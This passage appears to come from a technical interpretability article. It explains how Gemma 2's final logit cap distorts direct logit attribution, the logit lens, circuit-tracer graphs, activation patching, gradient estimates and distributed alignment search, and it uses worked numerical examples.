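Suppose an intervention makes an MLP layer add another 10 to every raw logit. The raw logits for "Paris" and "Lyon" rise to 55 and 49, so their difference is still 6. The capped logits become 28.50 and 27.80, and the gap between them falls from 1.30 to 0.71. The odds fall to 2.0 to 1, as they do after removing the head. Attribution based on raw differences would assign 3 to the head and 0 to this change.

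A shift in the other direction makes the model more confident. Lowering both raw logits by 10, to 35 and 29, widens the capped gap to 2.28 and raises the odds to 9.8 to 1. For a small shared shift $\delta$, the capped gap between tokens 1 and 2 changes by approximately

$$-\,\delta\,\frac{(\hat z_1-\hat z_2)(\hat z_1+\hat z_2)}{900}.$$

In the example, each added unit lowers the gap by 0.077, or about 6%. The effect disappears only when the two capped logits have the same absolute value.

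With a final cap, the prediction loss depends on the average level of the logits, which was free to drift in Wortsman and colleagues' models. A model could learn to adjust its confidence through this level, since a component that raises all logits makes the model less certain about the leading tokens while preserving their order. Nobody appears to have looked for such components in Gemma 2.

Analysts can keep these effects visible by splitting each component's contributions into their average over the vocabulary and each token's deviation from that average. The deviations show which tokens the component favours. The average cancels from every difference between raw logits, but analysts need it to predict the component's effect on confidence.

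### Why the unembedding has to stay uncentred

Centring subtracts the average unembedding vector from every token's unembedding vector, so the raw logits at each position average zero. As the TransformerLens documentation explains, this makes analysts less likely to be misled by components that add something to every logit.

With a cap, centring changes the model's predictions. Suppose the raw logits in the "Paris" example average 10 over the vocabulary. Centring lowers 45 and 39 to 35 and 29, and the odds between the two tokens rise from 3.7 to 9.8. The average logit is the dot product of the average unembedding vector with the normalized residual stream, so it differs at every position and no fixed correction can undo the change. The loading function `from_pretrained` therefore checks for a final cap and leaves the unembedding uncentred if the model has one.

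That check is only in the loading function. The TransformerLens method `process_weights_` applies the same steps to a model already in memory, but it centres the unembedding by default without this check. Someone who loads Gemma 2 without processing and later calls this method should set `center_unembed=False`.

Subtracting the average unembedding vector by hand is harmless when attributing raw logit differences, because the average cancels, as long as the model keeps its original weights. The library's `tokens_to_residual_directions` returns a token's unembedding vector, which in Gemma 2 is the direction for the raw logit, before the cap. Its documentation has two warnings about the final norm but none about the cap. An analyst who sums the contributions along this direction, including the norm's gain and denominator, should get 45 for "Paris", while the model returns the capped value, 27.15.

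### Entropy neurons

A shared shift changes confidence without changing the ranking of the tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes "entropy neurons", single units in the last MLP layer that have the same effect through the final norm. They have unusually large output weights, but they write almost entirely to directions that the unembedding maps nearly to zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. Writing to them lengthens the residual stream vector, which raises the norm's denominator and shrinks all the logits together.

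To test this, they fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured the change in loss over 25,600 tokens, once with the final denominator recomputed and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed a lot, and in some cases freezing the denominator left only a small fraction of the change in loss. Direct logit attribution also freezes the denominator, so it would miss most of these neurons' effect.

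Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, including the first-generation Gemma 2B, which has no final cap. In Gemma 2, the same mechanism could widen the gaps between the leading tokens instead of narrowing them. Suppose a neuron raises the denominator by 10% in the "Paris" example. The raw logits shrink to 40.9 and 35.5, and their difference falls from 6 to 5.5. But the cap is less flat at these lower values, so the capped gap rises from 1.30 to 1.48. This reversal occurs for small changes in the denominator whenever both raw logits are above about 23. The gaps between the leading tokens and tokens with logits near zero still shrink, so the net effect on entropy depends on how much probability those tokens hold.

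The cap also undermines one way of finding entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons with large output weights whose effect on the logits has low variance across the vocabulary, because adding nearly the same amount to all logits has little effect on a softmax. In a capped model, such a neuron could change confidence directly.

Three versions of the ablation would separate the two routes. The first recomputes everything after the unit, the second freezes the final norm's denominator, and the third also holds the vocabulary average of the logits at its original value. The difference between the first two results measures the effect through the norm, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of the shared shift through the cap.

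The paper also describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the log of the token's frequency. Their contributions vary across the vocabulary, so they do appear in a raw attribution. In Gemma 2, the cap would dampen their effect on tokens with high logits.

### Four ways to report a contribution

In this example, the raw logits of 45 for "Paris" and 39 for "Lyon" are each the sum of three parts. The head adds 3 to "Paris", an MLP layer adds 10 to both tokens, and everything else adds 32 to "Paris" and 29 to "Lyon". The table shows each part's effect on the logit difference between the two tokens, with the final denominator frozen.

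| Method | Head | MLP layer | Everything else | Sum | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw contributions | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 6.00 | What put "Paris" ahead of "Lyon"? |
| Raw contributions times local slope | 0.54 | −0.77 | −1.68 | −1.91 | How fast would the capped gap change if this part grew? |
| Average over a path from zero | 1.81 | −0.59 | 0.09 | 1.30 | How can the observed capped gap be divided up? |
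| Removal with the cap recomputed | 0.59 | −0.98 | −1.29 | −1.68 | How much of the capped gap would disappear without this part? |

The head favours "Paris" under all four methods, but the estimated size of its effect varies by a factor of five. For everything else combined, the sign also depends on the method. That combined contribution favours "Paris" by 3 before the cap, but it also pushes both logits deep into the cap, so removing it would widen the capped gap.

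Multiplying by the slope treats the cap as a straight line. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* applies the same kind of gradient estimate to whole models. The head's estimated effect of 0.54 is close to the 0.59 drop from removing it because the head's contribution is small. If a component supplied 30 of the 45 units for "Paris", the slope would predict that removing it lowers the capped logit by 5.4, but the actual drop would be 13.3.

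The slope-weighted contributions also don't add up to the gap. Their sum, −1.91, is the rate at which the gap changes when all raw logits grow by the same factor. This rate is negative, which explains the reversal above, where dividing the logits by 1.1 raised the gap by 0.17.

To attribute a token's log probability rather than its lead over one other token, an analyst can use the bracketed expression from the corrected ACC++ formula, setting $\alpha = 1$ and replacing key positions with vocabulary tokens.

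The path average is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. As with a capped attention score, it multiplies every raw contribution by the ratio of the capped value to the raw one, which is 0.60 for "Paris" and 0.66 for "Lyon". The results add up to the capped gap, apart from rounding. The final denominator has to stay frozen along the path. A contrasting prompt may again be a more natural baseline than zero.

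Removing a component gives its exact direct effect if the analyst also recomputes the final normalization denominator, using the same correction as for a normalized attention score, and then applies the cap.

Raw contributions are the best starting point for finding a mechanism because they are additive and show what puts one token ahead of another. They should be reported with each component's average contribution across the vocabulary and the capped logits of the relevant tokens. Claims about how much a component changes a probability should be based on removing the component and recomputing both the denominator and the cap.

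### The logit lens

Applying the logit lens to an intermediate layer of Gemma 2 without the final cap gives the correct ranking of tokens but the wrong probabilities.

This can change how a prediction appears to develop across layers. Suppose the raw logits for "Paris" and "Lyon" are 20 and 14 at a middle layer and 45 and 39 at the last. Considering only these two tokens, a lens without the cap gives "Paris" 99.8% at both layers. With the cap, its probability falls from 98.8% to 79%, because the later layers raise both logits into a flatter part of the cap while the raw difference stays at 6. Someone who sees only the capped probabilities could conclude that later layers add evidence against "Paris", so a plot of them should also show the raw difference.

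A lens meant to show what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers needs to include the cap. In TransformerLens, the cap is in the model's forward function and not in the unembedding module, so calling `ln_final` and then `unembed` gives uncapped logits. Passing the intermediate residual stream to the model with `start_at_layer` set to the total number of layers skips all the blocks but applies the norm, the unembedding and the cap.

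Ranks are safer to compute from raw logits, since rounding can create ties after the cap. In bfloat16, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so raw logits of 61 and 62 both come out as 29.0.

The cap preserves the order of logits, but it can reorder the changes a feature makes to them. Interpretability tools often describe a feature by the tokens whose unembedding vectors it matches best. Suppose a feature adds 3 to the raw logit of "Paris", which starts at 45, and 2 to the raw logit of another token, which starts at 10. The capped logit rises by 0.50 for "Paris" and by 1.75 for the other token, but the usual list would still put "Paris" first. The list correctly describes what the feature writes, but not which capped logits it changes most on a given prompt.

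### What circuit-tracer attributes to

Attribution graphs extend direct logit attribution to the whole network. Their nodes are input tokens, features, reconstruction errors and output logits, and each edge is the direct effect of one node on another. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building these graphs, with Gemma 2 2B as the main example. The features come from transcoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input using a sparse set of features.

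The library freezes attention patterns and norm denominators, which makes everything up to the raw logits linear. The description doesn't list the final cap among the frozen operations, so the edges into a logit node can be exact direct effects only on the raw logit, or on the raw logit minus a shared average. The paper gives no indication that logit nodes in Gemma 2 graphs need different treatment.

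One way to check a particular version of the software is to use a feature in the last layer, which has only a direct path to the output. If the target is the raw logit, the feature's edge to "Paris" should equal the dot product of the vector it adds to the residual stream with the unembedding vector for "Paris", including the final gain and frozen denominator. If the edge is only 0.18 times this value, the software has included the slope of the cap. If edges to several tokens are all off by the same amount, the software has subtracted a shared average.

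The library does use probabilities to choose which logits to include. By default, it takes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if a smaller number covers 95% of the probability. Its default version of Gemma 2 is built on TransformerLens, which applies the cap before returning logits. In the "Paris" example, the capped probabilities are 79% for "Paris" and 21% for "Lyon", so the graph would include both tokens. Without the cap, "Paris" alone would pass the 95% threshold and the graph would omit "Lyon".

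For a graph of a single logit, it makes little difference whether the target is raw or capped, because including the slope would multiply every edge into that node by the same number and leave their relative sizes unchanged. The choice matters when the target is a difference between two logits, which Hanna and colleagues also support. The slopes are 0.18 for "Paris" and 0.26 for "Lyon", so an MLP layer that adds 10 to both logits gets an attribution of 0 for the raw difference and −0.77 for the capped difference. A feature that raises many logits at once can therefore be missing from a graph of the raw difference even though it affects the model's confidence.

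Users can build a capped version. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* lists a demonstration of custom targets, which can be specific logits or directions. A suitable direction is $0.18\,u_{\text{Paris}} - 0.26\,u_{\text{Lyon}}$, where the coefficients are slopes computed separately for each prompt. The resulting edges estimate how small changes affect the capped gap, with the limitations of any local slope.

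Interventions run the model forward, so their results include the effect of the cap. Hanna and colleagues tested a graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Gemma 2 2B gave "Austin" a probability of 44.1%, and the next most likely token, "not", had 7.7%. They multiplied the activations of features for Texas by −4 and set features for California to ten times their original values. "Sacramento" then became the most likely answer, at 30.3%, and "Austin" fell to 8.7%. This is good evidence that the features influence the answer.

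As with measured attention weights, the probabilities don't determine the size of the raw lead. "Austin" originally led "not" by 1.75 in capped logits. The contributions in a graph of the raw difference would have to sum to about 1.75 if both raw logits were near zero, but to 6.6 if the raw logit for "Austin" were 42.

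## Patching and gradient methods when the output is capped

Direct logit attribution measures only what a component adds to the final residual stream. To include the component's effects through later layers, researchers change an internal state and run the rest of the model. These measurements remain valid under a final cap, but the cap makes faster gradient-based estimates less accurate and changes how the size of an effect should be interpreted.

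### Copying a state from one run into another

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher saves an MLP layer's output on one prompt, inserts it into the run on the other, and measures the change in the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift in these logits indicates that the layer carries information about the landmark.

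The source run supplies the state, and the base run receives it. The model applies the cap after the patch, so the result is a valid measurement of the released model. If the researcher replaces the whole residual stream after the last layer, at the last position, the patched run must give exactly the source run's logits, with or without a cap. This makes the replacement a good test of the code.

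Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring the logit difference because it is mostly linear in the residual stream. A component that adds one unit to the difference gets a score of one, whatever the other components do. A final cap removes this advantage. Suppose the raw logits are 45 for "Paris" and 20 for "Rome" in the base run and the reverse in the source run. Switching prompts changes the raw difference by 50, but with a cap of 30 the capped difference changes by only 19.3. Raising "Rome" from 20 to 32.5 and lowering "Paris" from 45 to 32.5 each account for 25% of the raw change, but the first accounts for 33% of the capped change and the second for 17%.

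Capping the logits, like capping attention scores, can make independent components look redundant. If two components each add 12.5 to the raw logit for "Rome", restoring either one in the "Paris" run produces 33% of the total effect, but removing either one from the "Rome" run eliminates only 17% of it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a similar pattern in components that really back each other up.

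### Comparisons with uncapped models

A capped logit difference is still the log odds between two tokens, so it can be used to compare different models' predictions, but not how much their components write, as explained earlier. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5 on a name-completion task, or odds of 33 to 1. A patch that lowers the leading raw logit by 3.5 would bring an uncapped model to even odds. In Gemma 2, starting from the same odds with a leading raw logit of 42, the same patch would reduce the odds only to about 14 to 1.

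Many studies divide each effect by the total effect of switching prompts. This helps when comparing models, which often have different absolute logit scales, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes. But dividing by a constant can't correct for a cap whose slope changes with the logit, as the shares of 33% and 17% show.

### Gradient estimates

Patching every component separately takes many runs. Attribution patching, a gradient method, needs only one backward pass. It multiplies the output's gradient in the base run by the change in each component's state, which assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate. This assumption can be poor even without a cap. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates correlated only weakly with true patching effects (an R² of 0.27) and tended to be about twice their size.

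Capping the final logits adds another nonlinearity at the end of every path. The table shows its effect in the "Paris" and "Rome" example, assuming that the raw logits change linearly.

| Change in raw logits | Actual change in capped difference | Gradient at the base run | With second-order correction | Gradient at the midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Rome" rises from 20 to 45 | 9.7 | 16.5 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
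| "Paris" falls from 45 to 20 | 9.7 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Both | 19.3 | 21.0 | 16.4 | 18.4 |

The base-run gradient is only 9% off for the combined change because it overestimates one logit's rise and underestimates the other's fall, and these errors partly cancel. There is no such cancellation for a component that affects only one logit, so an accurate total doesn't show that the estimates for individual components are accurate.

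The second-order correction comes from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. With $\delta$ for the change in a state, $g$ for the gradient and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, the corrected estimate is

$$g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^T H\,\delta .$$

Zhang and Wang divide the absolute size of the correction by that of the original estimate to get a warning score, and suggest checking components that score above about 0.3. In the example, the scores are 0.49 for "Rome", 0.75 for "Paris" and 0.22 for both together. The correction improves the estimates for the separate changes but worsens the estimate for the combined change. For large changes, they recommend splitting the path into several steps and correcting each one.

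In their tests on factual prompts, the average error for the five components with the largest true effects was 52% of the range of true effects in Gemma 2 2B and 61% in Gemma 2 9B. These errors weren't unusual, since the figure was 53% in Llama-3.1-8B and 69% in Pythia-410M, neither of which has a cap. How much the cap contributed to the error in Gemma 2 is unknown, because they measured log probabilities and didn't run the models without the cap.

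Gradient methods can easily avoid errors from the cap itself by estimating the change in each raw logit and then applying the cap exactly. This takes one backward pass for each answer token instead of one for their logit difference. The remaining error comes from the final norm and the layers before it. *AtP* (2024) deals with a similar problem in attention, where a gradient taken in a flat part of the softmax can miss a large effect. It recomputes the softmax exactly and uses gradients only for what follows.

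### Learning which direction to copy

Distributed alignment search (DAS) copies only part of a state. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the states in the base and source runs, and $\Delta = h_s - h_b$. For a direction $d$ of length one, the patched state is

$$h_b + (d\cdot\Delta)\,d .$$

DAS trains $d$ on many pairs of prompts, usually with a loss that is lower when the model gives the source prompt's answer. Researchers often take a large effect as evidence that $d$ represents the concept that differs between the prompts.

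Copying a state only along a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why in *Whose Effect Is It?*. If $w$ is the gradient of the log odds and $\Delta$ is the change made by copying the whole state, the first-order effect of a unit direction $d$ (its effect if the gradient stayed constant) is $(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$. Suppose $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Copying the whole state has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. The learned direction has a larger effect than the whole state because it leaves out a component that would move the output back.

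If all pairs contrast the same two answers, a single angle predicts the largest possible first-order effect before any training. With $\theta$ for the angle between the average change in state and the gradient,

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole state}} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

The median angle in the uncapped models was 79.7 degrees, which gives a ratio of 3.3.

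A final cap undermines this prediction. Without a cap, the gradient with respect to the normalized state is the difference between the two answers' unembedding vectors, with the norm's gain included, so it is the same for every pair up to sign. With a cap, each vector is multiplied by the cap's slope at that answer's logit before the subtraction. These slopes differ between prompts, so the gradients no longer share one direction.

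### Gemma 2 with and without its cap

Tanyel and Ayvaz studied fourteen models from six families, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks from six published sources. The tasks covered grammar, the sentiment of reviews, facts about cities and people, and name completion. Most of the analysis concerned the final residual stream at the last position, where the effect of copying the whole state is known exactly. DAS with the usual loss exceeded that effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 combinations of model and task where some direction could exceed it. A loss that targeted the whole-state effect instead missed it by a median of 3.0%. The excess also appeared in the thirteen models without a cap, so the cap can't be its cause.

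First-order predictions worked less well for Gemma 2 9B, the only capped model Tanyel and Ayvaz tested. To find out why, they measured it with and without its final cap, keeping the weights, prompts and hidden states the same, and compared the results with those for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

| Measure | With the cap | Without it | Other three models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median first-order error for the whole-state effect, as a share of that effect | 0.061 | 0.033 | 0.025–0.039 |
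| Tasks in which a trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Median error of the ratio predicted from the angle, compared with first-order calculations (absolute log ratio) | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.046–0.050 |
| Extent to which gradients share one direction (1 = completely) | 0.980 | 0.99988 | 0.99995–0.99996 |

Removing Gemma 2's cap makes its first two measures similar to those of the other models. It closes about three quarters of the gap in the angle's error, so the cap doesn't account for all of Gemma 2's difference.

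The 21% is 40 of 190 tasks, a larger set than the main analysis used. In the main set of 71 Gemma 2 tasks, trained directions exceeded the predicted maximum in 34, or in 25 after correction for multiple tests. Tanyel and Ayvaz also searched directly for the best direction on the test pairs. The direction they found significantly exceeded the predicted maximum in 47 of the 71 tasks with the cap and in none without it.

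The angle was a much worse predictor of how large an effect a direction can actually have. For tasks with two possible answers, its median error was 28% in Gemma 2, compared with 2.1–5.6% in the uncapped models. This test is stricter than the one in the table because it compares the prediction with measured effects instead of other first-order values. So if a trained direction in Gemma 2 has a larger effect than predicted, that is not evidence of a mechanism the theory missed.

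### Why the estimates come out too low

Tanyel and Ayvaz took their gradients at the midpoint between the base and source states. At that point, the raw logits of the two answers had a median magnitude of about 42, or 1.4 times the cap, where the slope of the capping function is only 0.22.

Beyond a depth of about 0.66, the slope falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Its average along a straight path is therefore greater than its value at the midpoint, so a midpoint gradient gives too low an estimate. In the example with "Paris" and "Rome", the estimate is 18.4 instead of 19.3.

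The final norm makes this error larger. The midpoint between two states of equal length, where the gradient is taken, is shorter than either state unless they point the same way. The norm scales it back up, which pushes its raw logits further from zero, into a flatter part of the cap. In Gemma 2, the median push was 0.042 times the cap, or about 1.3 units, which lowers the cap's slope by about 7% at the median depth.

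Tanyel and Ayvaz calculated from the saved logits that, across 57 tasks, the cap adds a median of 0.136 to the log of the ratio of the true whole-state effect to its first-order estimate. If the path were straight, the cap would add only 0.030. The cap's contribution alone can exceed the total error of 0.061 in the table because errors from other sources may partly offset it.

The authors label this mechanism exploratory. They separated Gemma 2 from the other models only after seeing its results, and they had no other capped model to test. The calculation also leaves part of the effect unexplained. The cap raised the logarithm of the best direction's effect, relative to its prediction, by a median of 0.26, about twice the shift for the whole state. The evidence that the cap causes most of the discrepancy is stronger, because it comes from removing the cap and changing nothing else.

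### A procedure for capped models

Analysts should save the raw logits of both answers in the base, source and patched runs, because how deep these logits are into the cap indicates how far to trust a gradient. Across the 57 Gemma 2 tasks, depth at the midpoint had a rank correlation of 0.88 with how much the cap raised the best direction's effect relative to its predicted effect. This finding is also exploratory.

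The prompts need a start-of-text token. Without it, Gemma 2 named the wrong person in two name-completion tasks, and switching prompts changed the log odds by about −15. With the token, the change was between 10.7 and 12.9. If patching effects were expressed as shares of this total change, the wrong sign would reverse their meaning.

Researchers should report each effect in both raw and capped logits. If a component has similar raw effects on two prompts but different capped effects, the cap explains the difference. If the raw effects also differ, the cause lies before the cap.

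The raw logits saved from a run with a fixed patch are already the model's output without the final cap, so the model doesn't need to be run again. Gemma 2's attention cap must stay on, since removing it would change the hidden states. For DAS, measuring an existing direction without the final cap shows how the cap changes that direction's effect, and training a new direction without it shows whether the cap influenced which direction DAS chose.

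If a gradient estimate disagrees with the patching result only when the cap is on, the cap causes the disagreement. If the two still disagree without the cap, the error comes from the final norm or earlier layers, and a second-order correction or several smaller steps may help.

Only effects measured on the capped logits describe the predictions of the released Gemma 2. Effects measured on the raw logits describe what its components write before the cap is applied. Probabilities computed without the cap belong to a model that Google neither trained nor released, so they are useful for diagnosis but not as findings about Gemma 2's behaviour.
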